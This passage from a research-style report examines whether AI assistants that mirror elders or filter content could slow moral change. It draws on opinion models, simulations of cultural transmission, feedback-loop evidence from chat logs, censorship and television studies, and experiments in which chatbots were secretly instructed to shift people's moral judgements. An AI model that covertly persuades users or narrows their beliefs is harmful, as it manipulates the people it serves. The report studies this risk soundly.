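|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence, no filter | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AI mirrors the youngest adults | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| AI mirrors everyone | 8.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
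| AI mirrors the two oldest cohorts | 8.2 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| AI frozen at 25 per cent | 8.2 | 4.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Filter halves each cohort's step | 9.2 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Polls of the average would not detect the filter's effect early on. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and after ten years the filter has lowered the average by less than one point. After thirty years it has lowered the average by five points, but by then nobody can observe what the average would have been without the filter. Researchers also could not tell a frozen record from a panel of living elders in the first decade, since both begin at 25 per cent.

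The wait is longer still if measured from when the filter is switched on. Inglehart (2007) expected cohorts raised in a new era of prosperity to begin entering the electorate only ten or fifteen years after that era began. Likewise, the effects of a filter that reaches children at age eight will not appear in adult surveys for a decade.

Monitoring would work better if it concentrated on people who had just come of age. The first filtered cohort is five points below where it would have been without filtering. A large enough survey of young adults could detect that difference if there were a comparable unfiltered group. A narrowing range of opinion is another early sign. In the example, the gap between the most and least supportive cohorts shrinks from 50 points to 45 in the first decade and to 25 by the sixth. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, also propose loss of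 diversity as an early indicator that beliefs are becoming hard to change.

### Changing the assumptions

Support cannot exceed 100 per cent, and without any AI the third new cohort would reach that limit. With this limit, the whole population accepts the norm after 80 years without the filter and after 110 years with it. The gap in average support between the two cases peaks at 7.5 points and then closes. The limit therefore turns a permanent difference in pace into a thirty-year delay, which is still a large part of a life for a woman who wants to choose her husband. The limit makes no difference to the frozen record, which keeps newcomers' support at 65 per cent when λ is 0.2.

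The example also assumes that adults never change their minds. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* finds that both replacement and within-cohort change reduced American support for laws against interracial marriage, in proportions that shifted over time. If every adult moves three points a decade towards the norm, whatever the assistant does, and newcomers still enter ten points above the youngest adults, every pace rises by three points. Change then runs at 13 points a decade without AI, 8 with the filter and 7.2 with an assistant that mirrors the two oldest cohorts, so the proportional loss is smaller than when adults never change their minds.

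When adults' views change a great deal, the effect on newcomers makes little difference to the overall pace. Replacement supplied only about eight of the 27 points that American acceptance of same-sex relationships gained after 2002, so halving it would have reduced the gain by about four points. But if adults moved three points a decade *against* the norm, the filter would cut the pace from seven points a decade to two. An assistant that influenced adults as well as newcomers would slow change more than the formula implies.

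Young people might also react against an assistant that they recognise as speaking for the council, which would make λ negative. At a λ of −0.05, an assistant that mirrors the two oldest cohorts raises the long-run pace to 13.5 points. More plausibly, some would follow it and others would rebel. If half the newcomers had a λ of 0.2 and half a λ of −0.05, the average would rise by 6.9 points a decade, a moderate pace that would hide the split in how newcomers react to the elders.

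The most important assumption in the example is that each cohort starts from the views of people slightly older, not from other sources of ideas. Any shift the assistant prevents in one cohort is therefore also missing from the next cohort's starting point. Suppose instead that schooling and prosperity would bring newcomers to 80 per cent, then 90, whatever the previous cohort believed. An assistant with a λ of 0.2 that mirrors the two oldest cohorts would then leave the long-run pace at ten points a decade, with newcomers a constant 14 points below the level they would otherwise have reached. Even the frozen record would slow the pace only to eight points a decade.

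Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, reach the same division with a different model. There, each person has an assistant that learns their values with a delay and pulls them back towards their own past views, while social conditions move on and people adapt to them. If outside forces alone drive those conditions, they change as fast as ever and people fall further behind. At the model's default settings, the assistant doubles the lag from 20 time steps to 40. If conditions also respond to what people believe, as when laws follow opinion, the pace itself falls:

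pace = outside pace ÷ [1 + (k ÷ w) × (1 + a ÷ m)]

Here k is how strongly institutions follow opinion, w is how quickly people adapt to conditions, a is the strength of the assistant's pull, and m is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. When k equals w, society moves at half the outside pace without an assistant. With an assistant, if a also equals m, it moves at a third of the outside pace. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

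Trust between people and the AI could make matters worse. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI that has learned from their estimates. When the AI repeats their views back to them, they mistake this for independent evidence. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the number of people, the AI's trust in each person, and each person's trust in the AI. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. The model concerns a fact with a true value, so it applies to marriage customs only by analogy. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how far independent sources would counteract this feedback. Still, the model suggests that a constant λ may be too optimistic, because people who hear their own opinions confirmed may become less willing to change them.

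An assistant could also speed up change by replacing some of the advice young people get from parents and grandparents, whose influence is already included in the ten-point step. Suppose newcomers already give the two oldest cohorts a weight of 0.2, and the country changes by ten points a decade. The formula then implies that the newcomers' own step, without the elders' influence, would be nearly 24 points. If an assistant that mirrored all adults equally took over the elders' share of influence, the pace would rise to 12.7 points a decade.

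## What simulations of cultural transmission find about learning from the old

In the imaginary country, giving weight to old people's views slows change almost by definition. Researchers have simulated how customs spread without assuming this, and one simulation produced the opposite result. *Old and Young Individuals' Role in Cultural Change* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) found that young people were an important source of change, but that culture changed more slowly when people learned mainly from others their own age than when they learned mainly from elders.

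### Elders as a store of customs

The simulated population has 100 members. Each of them has or lacks each custom in circulation, and has a preference about it that runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking). The simulation repeats these steps 20,000 times:

1. Each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of inventing a custom, so a new one appears about every ten steps. Members' first reactions to it are random.
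2. Each member meets another and looks at that person's customs. A member who likes them overall will probably copy, one who dislikes them probably won't, and an indifferent one copies about half the time.
3. A member who copies takes over one custom, chosen at random, along with the other person's preference about it. If the other person lacks that custom, the copier drops it.
4. Each member has a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. The newborn who takes their place has no customs and likes everything.

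Preferences also occasionally change at random. Under these rules, older members had had time to collect customs, so they copied others less than younger members did, and others copied them more.

Acerbi and colleagues then changed who met whom. In one version, each member picked three others at random and learned from the oldest. In another, each learned from the one closest to their own age. The researchers measured the rate of change by comparing the full table of who had which custom from one step to the next. Compared with random meetings, the rate was about the same or sometimes higher when members favoured elders, and lower when they favoured peers.

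The reason is that elders preserve customs. If a young inventor dies before anyone copies her, her custom is lost. Customs survive better when newcomers learn from people who have collected many of them, and a population with more customs has more that can change. Length of life had a similar effect. Populations with shorter lives generally changed faster, until lives became so short that new customs disappeared with their inventors.

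This result may not apply to the replacement of one moral norm by another. Customs in the simulation accumulate, and having one never rules out having another. But a society cannot both require a father's consent to a marriage and not require it, and accumulating more customs does not make it replace one rule with the other.

The measure of change also gives higher scores to cultures with more customs. In the published pseudocode, a newborn takes over a dead member's row, so the death of someone with 40 customs seems to register as 40 changes, even if no custom has become more or less common. A custom that spreads and then vanishes counts as change twice. The simulated elders also differ from a filter in that they hide nothing. The simulation is therefore better evidence that cutting young people off from elders would impoverish a culture than that deferring to elders would speed up moral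 change.

Two related models suggest why a source that never changes could become influential. *Cultural evolution developing its own rules* (Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru, 2006) found that when people can copy one another's rules for copying, populations move rapidly towards conservatism. Someone who seldom copies keeps displaying the same customs, so others have more chances to adopt both those customs and the reluctance to copy. *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2009) found that openness lasts better when newcomers learn gradually, from many people, and have a lot to learn.

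An assistant that runs on elders' stored ratings would be an extreme case of the conservative individual, since everyone would consult it and it would copy nobody. If young people asked it instead of many different adults, they would also lose one of the conditions that kept people open in the 2009 model. Neither model contains such a system, so this is an extrapolation.

### When it pays to copy the old

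The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that the speed of social change determines how much people listen to their elders. When change is slow, young people grow up in much the same world as their parents did, so old people's experience still applies. When change is fast, young people turn to one another. If she was right, a historian who finds influential elders in a slow-changing society cannot assume that the elders slowed the change.

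Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, turned Mead's idea into a model. At any time there is one right behaviour, such as eating the plants that are safe. At each step, conditions change with probability u, which makes what everyone knew useless. People learn only once, when young, either by trial and error or by copying an adult. Those with the wrong behaviour are less likely to survive, and σ (sigma) is their chance of surviving a step divided by the chance for someone with the right behaviour.

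Suppose that a share q of the people of a certain age have the right behaviour. One step later, the share among the survivors is:

new share = (1 − u)q ÷ [q + (1 − q)σ]

The u lowers the share because knowledge goes out of date. The σ raises it because people with the wrong behaviour die sooner. The share therefore rises with age if:

q < 1 − u ÷ (1 − σ)

If the wrong behaviour cuts survival by a tenth and conditions change once in 100 steps, old people are better guides than young ones unless more than 90 per cent of the young get it right anyway. That threshold falls to 50 per cent if conditions change once in 20 steps. It reaches zero at once in ten steps, so the young are always the better guides.

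Deffner and McElreath call the effect of σ "demographic filtering", meaning that reaching old age is some evidence of having behaved in the right way. This applies to knowing which plants are poisonous, but a belief about who may choose a bride's husband probably has little effect on how long the believer lives. When σ is 1, old age is no evidence of right behavior, and elders are either as well informed as the young or more out of date. The model also assumes that there is a right answer, which is what people dispute about marriage.

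In simulations of 1,000 people, a habit of copying the old seldom evolved when copying was perfect, even for useful knowledge. Where conditions were stable and the right behaviour mattered a great deal, nearly everyone already had it, so it made no difference whom a young person copied. Where conditions changed fairly often, copying the young did better, because they were the most likely to have learned since the last change. Copying the old became common only when 30 per cent of copying attempts failed. This suggests relying on elders for things that are hard to learn.

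Deffner and McElreath found that differences between places gave copying the old a slight advantage, even without copying errors. They divided 2,000 simulated people among four habitats, each with its own right behaviour, and let some migrate. Migrants arrived with the wrong behaviour and died sooner, so an old person was more likely to know the local ways.

Heavy reliance on inherited knowledge also slowed recovery after conditions changed. In one comparison, where the right behaviour improved survival, 98 per cent of people learned by copying. Almost everyone eventually had the right behaviour, but the population took longer to recover because so few people were still finding things out for themselves. Where the behaviour affected only the number of children people had, 38 per cent copied and recovery was quicker. An assistant that made elders' knowledge very easy to obtain could slow recovery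 in the same way if it led young people to stop testing that knowledge.

### The people available to copy

Restricting newcomers to teachers of a certain age can change a culture even if newcomers have no preference about what to copy. Kandler, Fogarty and Karsdorp (2023), in *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission*, simulated 100,000 people, each with one version of a custom, such as a way of decorating pots. Newcomers copied a randomly chosen person and very occasionally invented a new version. The mixture of ages made little difference to variety when newcomers could copy anyone, but variety fell sharply when they could copy only people who had learned in the previous step. With 2 per cent of people dying at each step, the restricted culture was about as diverse as that of an ageless population of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 without the restriction.

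When Kandler and colleagues let newcomers copy only the young, there were so few people to copy that chance eliminated many versions of a cultural trait. Adding people a few years older restored much of the usual pattern. The simulation restricted copying to the young, not the old, but a panel of nine elders would also be a very small pool. It might reduce variety even if the elders had no wish to do so.

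The study also shows that such a restriction would be hard to detect from one survey. A standard statistical test for random copying often failed to recognize it when newcomers copied from a restricted pool. An outsider could therefore mistake a lack of alternatives for a shared taste. A machine-learning method that allowed for unknown age limits did better, though it still misclassified about a tenth of the random samples.

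In many societies, young children copy their parents more than anyone else, and researchers have usually assumed that this slows change. Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman (2019), in *The life history of learning*, found that learning from parents could help a useful new custom spread. Their model has five stages of life, from infancy to old age, and draws on observations of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa. Aka children learn mostly from their parents until about 12, while children in neighbouring farming communities turn to peers and other adults much earlier.

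If a custom helps people raise more children, it is more common among parents than in the population as a whole, so a child who learns from a parent is more likely to have a teacher who knows it. If it helps people survive instead, it becomes more common in the whole population, and it gains a greater advantage when people learn from a wider circle.

But the model's assumptions favour older teachers. People can gain the custom but never lose it, and it starts out equally rare at every age, so older people soon become the most likely to have it. New moral norms often begin among the young, and a parent would then be less likely than a friend to hold the new norm, so learning from parents would slow its spread. Parents may have the most influence on the kinds of values this report covers. Fogarty and colleagues cite Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues (1982), who found that Stanford undergraduates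 got more than 80 per cent of their religious and political leanings from their parents, but most of their tastes in entertainment from other people.

A custom can also change who teaches whom. Farming, for example, takes parents into the fields and leaves children with other children. In some conditions, such a custom promotes its own spread. An AI assistant that answered questions children once asked their parents would also change who teaches them, although no version of the model includes such an assistant.

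### Elders who retire into teaching

Some societies support old people who teach children unrelated to them, though the teachers no longer produce food. Goto and Plotkin (2026), in *When to retire*, modelled when this arrangement could establish itself. People begin as hunters and later retire to teach. The group shares whatever the remaining hunters catch:

catch per person = share still hunting × average catch of a hunter

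Each retirement lowers the first term and raises the second. In one example, an expert catches three times as much as an amateur, and a group of 1,000 without teachers catches 1.04 units per person. If 5 per cent of them teach, the catch rises to 2.68 units per person. In a group of 20, 5 per cent is one teacher, and the catch rises only to 1.29, because skill depends on the number of teachers, not their share of the population.

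When groups with different retirement customs compete, teaching can become established only above a critical population size. A small group usually fails to displace its neighbours if it retires people only slightly earlier than they do. To displace them, it has to adopt a clearly different custom all at once. Under some conditions, a population without teachers and a population with some teachers are both stable.

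In Goto and Plotkin's model of skill, experts always catch more than amateurs and the content of the lessons never changes, so the model cannot show whether teachers slow moral change. It does suggest a reason for caution about replacing elders. If an AI assistant took over their teaching and the community stopped supporting them, small steps might not be enough to restore the arrangement. The model also helps explain why a community would want elders to pass on certain kinds of knowledge. Goto and Plotkin's example is food taboos in Fiji, which steer pregnant and breastfeeding women away from sea creatures that carry toxins.

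### Feedback between people and AI

In all these models, people learn from other people, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis they learn from an AI that is also learning from them. In their model, certainty grows in a runaway feedback loop when the number of people, multiplied by people's trust in the AI and by the AI's trust in people, exceeds one.

Suppose 100 people each have one unit of evidence about some question. The AI trusts each person at 0.2, meaning it counts a fifth of the evidence they report, so it collects 20 units. Each person also trusts the AI at 0.2 and takes four units from it, without realising that some of this is their own evidence. At the next exchange, the AI collects 80 units from what people took, and each person takes 16 back. The confidence people borrow from the AI quadruples with each round trip, while their own observations add only one unit at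 a time, so chance errors in the early evidence outweigh anything they learn later. With trust at 0.05 in each direction, the borrowed confidence shrinks to a quarter with each round trip and fades.

Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold with 15 simulated runs at each setting. The group's estimates converged on the true value when the product was 0.9, but when it was 1.1, the group settled confidently on a false value in every run.

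They also ran a simulation in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions after consulting it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended at about 0.9.

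This shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but not that it would among real people. Copies of one language model may agree with each other more readily than people do. The simulated people also never talked to one another or saw new evidence, and either could have kept their views from converging.

### Evidence from chat logs

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

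Their main measure of diversity takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. Concepts that share a small branch, such as two kinds of prayer, count as similar, and concepts that share only the whole tree count as unrelated. The score runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when none are related.

If new versions learn from people's existing views and feed them back, diversity should begin to fall when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three arrival dates in the data, and each turn was statistically significant. The result for the last GPT-3.5 version is less certain because three other measures of diversity showed no significant fall.

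Qiu and colleagues then followed the heaviest users individually, to check whether the change came simply from different people using the site. This analysis covered 181 to 272 people, depending on the measure. After allowing for the date, language and other differences, all six measures fell with each new version, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

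Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering new uses for the technology, which would counteract any narrowing.

Feedback is only one possible explanation for the drops. A new version changes a chatbot's abilities and style as well as its training data, and people may have narrowed their questions because the new version handled some requests better or refused others. Another event near one of the dates could also have shifted the trend. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. No replication or published reply appears to have followed.

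The measure also records what people mention, which can change while their beliefs stay the same. A woman who asked about four religions in March and only her own in June may not have changed her mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues had users' languages and locations but not their ages, so the study cannot show whether the range of what people mentioned narrowed more among the young than among the old.

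### Adding age to the loop

Qiu and colleagues' equations allow trust to differ from person to person, which gives some idea of what would happen if an AI favoured elders. Certainty grows without limit if the AI's trust in each person, multiplied by that person's trust in the AI, adds up to more than one across everyone.

Suppose an assistant learns only from ten elders who never use it, and advises ninety young people from whom it never learns. For each person, the assistant's trust in them multiplied by their trust in it is zero, so there is no feedback loop. The assistant still pulls the young towards the elders' views but does not amplify those views. Now suppose the elders consult the assistant every day. If it trusts each of them at 0.5 and they trust it at 0.3, the products add up to 1.5. The elders would grow more certain from hearing their own opinions repeated, and the assistant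 would pass that certainty on to the young.

None of these models includes an AI that gives one age group's views extra weight. The models with births and deaths have only human teachers, and Qiu and colleagues' model has an AI but a fixed population that never ages. Testing the worry would require a simulation in which people are born, grow old and die, and must give up an old norm to accept a new one. The AI assistant would learn more from some age groups than from others, and young people could also listen to friends, parents and teachers.

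## What experiments show about controlling what people see and hear

In the numerical example, an assistant slows change only if it alters what newcomers believe, and a filter slows change only if young people would have learned something from the material it hides. Researchers can test both conditions. Some have compared people who gained a television channel, or a way around internet censorship, with similar people who did not. Others have measured moral judgements before and after a conversation with a chatbot.

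### Television in Brazil and India

Between 1960 and 2000, the average number of children per Brazilian woman fell from more than six to just over two. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time the law banned contraceptive advertising. Meanwhile, television spread from 8 per cent of households in 1970 to 81 per cent in 1991. Most of the country watched the evening soap operas on one network, Rede Globo, which showed unusually small families. In 115 of its soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 per cent had one.

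Globo's signal reached different places in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) uses this to compare births with and without the signal across 3,475 areas, allowing for lasting differences between the areas. Women's chance of giving birth in a given year was lower where they could receive Globo, by 6 per cent of the average, about the same difference as two more years of schooling made. The effect was stronger in poorer and less educated households.

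Several checks count against the possibility that Globo's signal reached more modern places earlier and that people there would have had fewer children anyway. Politicians handed out broadcasting licences largely as favours, and births in an area did not start to fall until the signal arrived. A rival network that showed Mexican and American imports had no significant effect on births. Parents within reach of Globo were also more likely to name their children after its characters, so they were evidently paying attention. The version La Ferrara and colleagues published in 2012 reports the same main findings.

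The effect was not significant among women aged 15 to 24, but it was 8 per cent of the average for women aged 25 to 34 and 11 per cent for those aged 35 to 44. Young women may still have been influenced by what they saw. Brazilian women were mostly having fewer children by stopping earlier, not by starting later, so a woman who decided at 20 that two children were enough would behave differently from her mother only when she was about 30. A change in young people's ideals can take a decade to show in their behaviour.

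The census recorded births, not opinions, so the study is indirect evidence about values. The effect was also small compared with the total decline in fertility, which halved between 1970 and 1991. Gatekeepers who kept Globo off the air would probably have delayed the change slightly but not prevented most of it.

The military government, itself a gatekeeper, had promoted the network. It subsidised credit for television sets and chose Globo as its partner because it wanted a shared national identity. Several of Globo's writers were in political trouble with that government and used their plots to spread new ideas about women's work, religion and marriage. A censor who looks for arguments can easily miss ideas conveyed through a story, such as one that shows a contented woman with one child.

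*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used interviews that asked women in rural India directly about their values. The interviews took place in 180 villages over three successive years, and cable television reached 21 of those villages during that period. After it arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, and less likely to want their next child to be a son. These changes appeared within the same year, so they occurred within cohorts of adults, which the American panels rarely found.

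Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran Jensen and Oster's analysis and reproduced most of the results, but found reasons to trust them less. Cable had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 53.8 per cent of the sample. The measure of attitudes to violence combined six situations in which a husband might beat his wife, and answers on three of them did not change. The strongest response was to a question that Jensen and Oster reported as being about a wife whose family had failed to provide the expected jewellery, but the interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect on attitudes was smaller and only marginally significant. On a stricter measure, which counts a woman as rejecting violence only if she rejects it in every situation, cable had no effect.

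Answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. About 80 per cent of women in Tamil Nadu accepted a beating over misused money, while in another survey only 3.1 per cent accepted one over an unpaid dowry. The study also had little statistical power because so few villages gained cable, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that some of its significant results may be false positives.

Television had its largest effect on less educated women in Brazil and none on uneducated women in India. Jensen and Oster did not examine what the women watched, so their data cannot explain the difference. In Brazil, Globo set its stories in familiar places and wrote them in everyday language, and births fell most among women close in age to the main characters. This suggests that people may need to recognise themselves in a way of life before it affects their own. If so, a filter that removed accounts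 by a community's own members could have more effect than one that removed foreign arguments for the same idea.

### Uncensored internet in Beijing

Television showed new ideas to people who were watching anyway, but people have to look for banned news. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether students at two Beijing universities would look for it if they could.

The researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates, set aside 331 who already had tools for getting round the censorship, and randomly assigned the rest to groups. Two-thirds of these students received 18 months' free use of a fast service that opened blocked websites, and two-thirds of that group were also encouraged to read foreign news during the first four months. The service logged every visit to a foreign website, as disclosed in its user agreement.

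Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55 per cent of the students who received the service without encouragement activated it, although 86 per cent of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated that account within a week. Regular users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, much of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

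The encouragement came in two stages. For two months, the students received newsletters about blocked news sites and how these often covered sensitive events differently. The students did not respond. For the next two months, Chen and Yang ran four quizzes with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Among students who had switched on the service, time spent reading the site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

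After the payments stopped, the encouraged students kept reading. Over the following year, they spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than other students with access, counting those who never used the service as zero. They read more in weeks when the site carried more news that the domestic press had left out. At the end, about 23 per cent of them paid to renew their access.

Their opinions changed as well. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the results, reports that the newly exposed students trusted the government 21.3 per cent less than students who had no exposure. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. On an index of everything that Chen and Yang measured, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

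The study measured political attitudes among some of China's most privileged students. Beliefs about who may marry whom might respond differently to a few minutes of reading a week. About a quarter of the participants also dropped out before the last survey, though at similar rates in each group. But the participants were undergraduates, so most were probably in the years when attitudes are least stable, and the study followed them for longer than most experiments of this kind.

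In an American Economic Association article about the research, Yang concluded that "we need to tell people where to look". The results suggest that this is not enough, because the newsletters had told the students where to look and they had not visited the site. Reading the site a few times changed their habits. But every encouraged student received the newsletters first, so the newsletters may have helped the quizzes to work.

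Chen and Yang had to pay their Beijing participants to do the reading, but schools can require it of pupils whether or not they are curious. The Beijing results are therefore consistent with research by Cantoni and colleagues (2017), which Chen and Yang cite among the evidence that state indoctrination has lasting effects on political attitudes.

### When a filter makes a difference

A filter can change someone's views only if that person would otherwise have looked for the hidden material or come across it. Most of the Beijing students did not look, so the firewall did not change what they read. But the sixteen-year-old in the valley asks for accounts by couples who married out, so the filter keeps her from reading them.

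Other young people in the valley may ask the assistant only practical questions, such as how much a wedding costs. An unfiltered answer might mention in passing a couple who married outsiders, and a filter would remove that mention. Chen and Yang's study provides little evidence about such chance encounters, because encryption hid what students searched for on Google or watched on YouTube. The closest evidence comes from the quizzes, which exposed students to material they had not chosen. This exposure changed what they chose to read for the next year.

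Filters can also reduce curiosity. Chen and Yang doubt that fear or a lack of interest in politics kept students from reading foreign news, because a payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome either. They think the students underestimated its value, and reading it raised both their trust in it and the price they would pay for access. If they are right, the students did not look for foreign news because they had grown up without it. The experiment would then understate a filter's effect, since it lifted censorship from twenty-year-olds whose habits had already adapted to it. Imposing the same filter on young people used to reading freely might provoke far more resistance.

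There is some evidence of that kind of resistance. Chen and Yang describe research by Hobbs and Roberts (2018) on China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Many people found tools to get back to Instagram and then used them to visit other blocked sites for the first time. In Chen and Yang's own study, some students noticed in April 2016 that the authorities had blocked *The Economist* and began spending more time reading it.

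A crude filter may therefore defeat its purpose by taking away something people already enjoy. An assistant that helps with homework, tells good jokes and leaves out only accounts of people marrying outside their group would give its users little reason to go elsewhere, and they might not know that anything was missing.

Filters also affect some young people more than others. Before the experiment, 22 per cent of the participants at the higher-ranked university already had tools for avoiding censorship, compared with 3.4 per cent at the other. These students came from richer and better-connected families. In a community with a filtered assistant, the young people with the fewest other sources would probably depend on it most, so the filter could widen differences within a cohort as well as slow change across the whole cohort.

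Friends pass on some of what a filter hides. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this is too little to inform the whole student population, even if many more students received access without encouragement. If every student received both, enough would start reading foreign news that censored information would reach everyone. Young people might pass on more about marriage if they discuss it more readily than politics, but less in a community where the subject is hard to raise.

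### Chatbots that argue about morality

An assistant's own stance could matter even if the assistant hides nothing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 people in Hong Kong whose average age was about 23. The participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that, unknown to them, had instructions to change their minds, and the other four with a second chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality.

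The persuading chatbot always argued against a participant's first rating, for leniency if they had rated the act above five and for strictness if they had rated it below five. Participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated them a third time about two weeks later. The table gives the average ratings for these 47.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
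|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral discussion | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation. It is safer to conclude only that the change lasted, although two weeks is much shorter than the two years between interviews in the American panels.

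Part of the change may have nothing to do with the chatbot. A woman who has just quarrelled with her boss may rate the manager's favouritism at nine, and at seven on a calmer day. When researchers repeat a question, unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise. The chatbot always argued against the first rating, so it argued in the same direction that chance would have moved the second. The steady average in the last row of the table can't show whether this happened, because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction of the argument at random for each scenario would have been a more convincing test.

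Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, since people can still like someone they know is trying to persuade them. The effect was also narrow, with no consistent lasting change in participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers.

Unlike most assistants in daily use, the chatbot in this experiment was instructed to persuade. Teng and colleagues cite a study closer to ordinary use, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after people were warned about the bias. If that result holds up, an assistant trained on elders' ratings might influence young people while helping them write a letter or a school essay, without arguing for anything.

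Older people change their answers too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each participant judged two well-known dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, pushing a man off a footbridge stops the trolley and saves the five. ChatGPT then argued against each decision.

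About a third reversed their judgement, 42 of the 130 in the switch dilemma and 48 in the footbridge dilemma. Older participants tended to do so more often, and in the switch dilemma their ratings also moved significantly further than the students' ratings. In the footbridge dilemma, older people with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's position. People who had been unsure of their first answer, or had found it difficult, were more open to the counterargument. Neither general trust in AI nor experience of using it made a difference.

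Everyone in the study received a counterargument, so the results do not show how many would have reversed their answer if the researchers had just asked again. On the six-point scale, a move from "slightly inappropriate" to "slightly appropriate" counts as a reversal. Tamura and colleagues also measured no lasting effect. Few people have a settled view about pushing strangers off bridges, but most elders have thought about marriage for decades. Unsure people moved more in the study, which suggests that elders would be harder to move on subjects they know well.

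Even so, the result complicates the idea of an assistant that passes influence from old to young, because elders who consult it may change their own views in whichever direction the assistant leans. If they also rate the answers it gives in training, some of what it later presents as the elders' judgement will have come from the AI.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI is more persuasive than a person. Teng and colleagues suggest that an AI's influence may last longer, because earlier research found that the influence of other people's opinions usually fades within about three days. However, this comparison draws on separate experiments that used different methods. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues (2025), which found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. They also cite recent work, including Landes and colleagues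 (2026), suggesting that people may find a model's moral explanations credible. If people and models are about equally persuasive, an assistant's advantage over a grandmother would come from how often young people consult it and how hard it is to tell whose opinion they are getting.

### A model that knows nothing after 1930

None of these chatbots spoke for an older generation. The closest experiment used Talkie, a language model trained only on English-language texts from before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to it changes how people see the past. Surveys have repeatedly found that people believe morality has declined, but ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed much the same for decades.

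The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to Talkie or to a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants first chatted freely with the model, then played a game in which they predicted whether it would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reasons it would give. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were morally better, and reported more reflection, than those who talked to GPT-5.5.

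This gives some support to the idea that an assistant expressing elders' views could provoke a backlash (a negative λ in the numerical example), since people may admire an earlier generation less after hearing directly what it thought. But Yakura and colleagues told participants before the game which kind of model they had. A young person using an assistant trained on a council's ratings might not know that its opinions came from elders, and so would have no reason to discount them.

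The study also measured opinions about the past, and people can think less of their great-grandparents' morals without changing their own views on marriage. Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size and fluency as well as in the age of its training text, so some of the effect may have come from talking to a less fluent model. A collection of old books and newspapers is also not much like an elder. An eighty-year-old today was born after the Second World War, has lived through the decades since, and may know the listener personally.

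### Testing an assistant that speaks for elders

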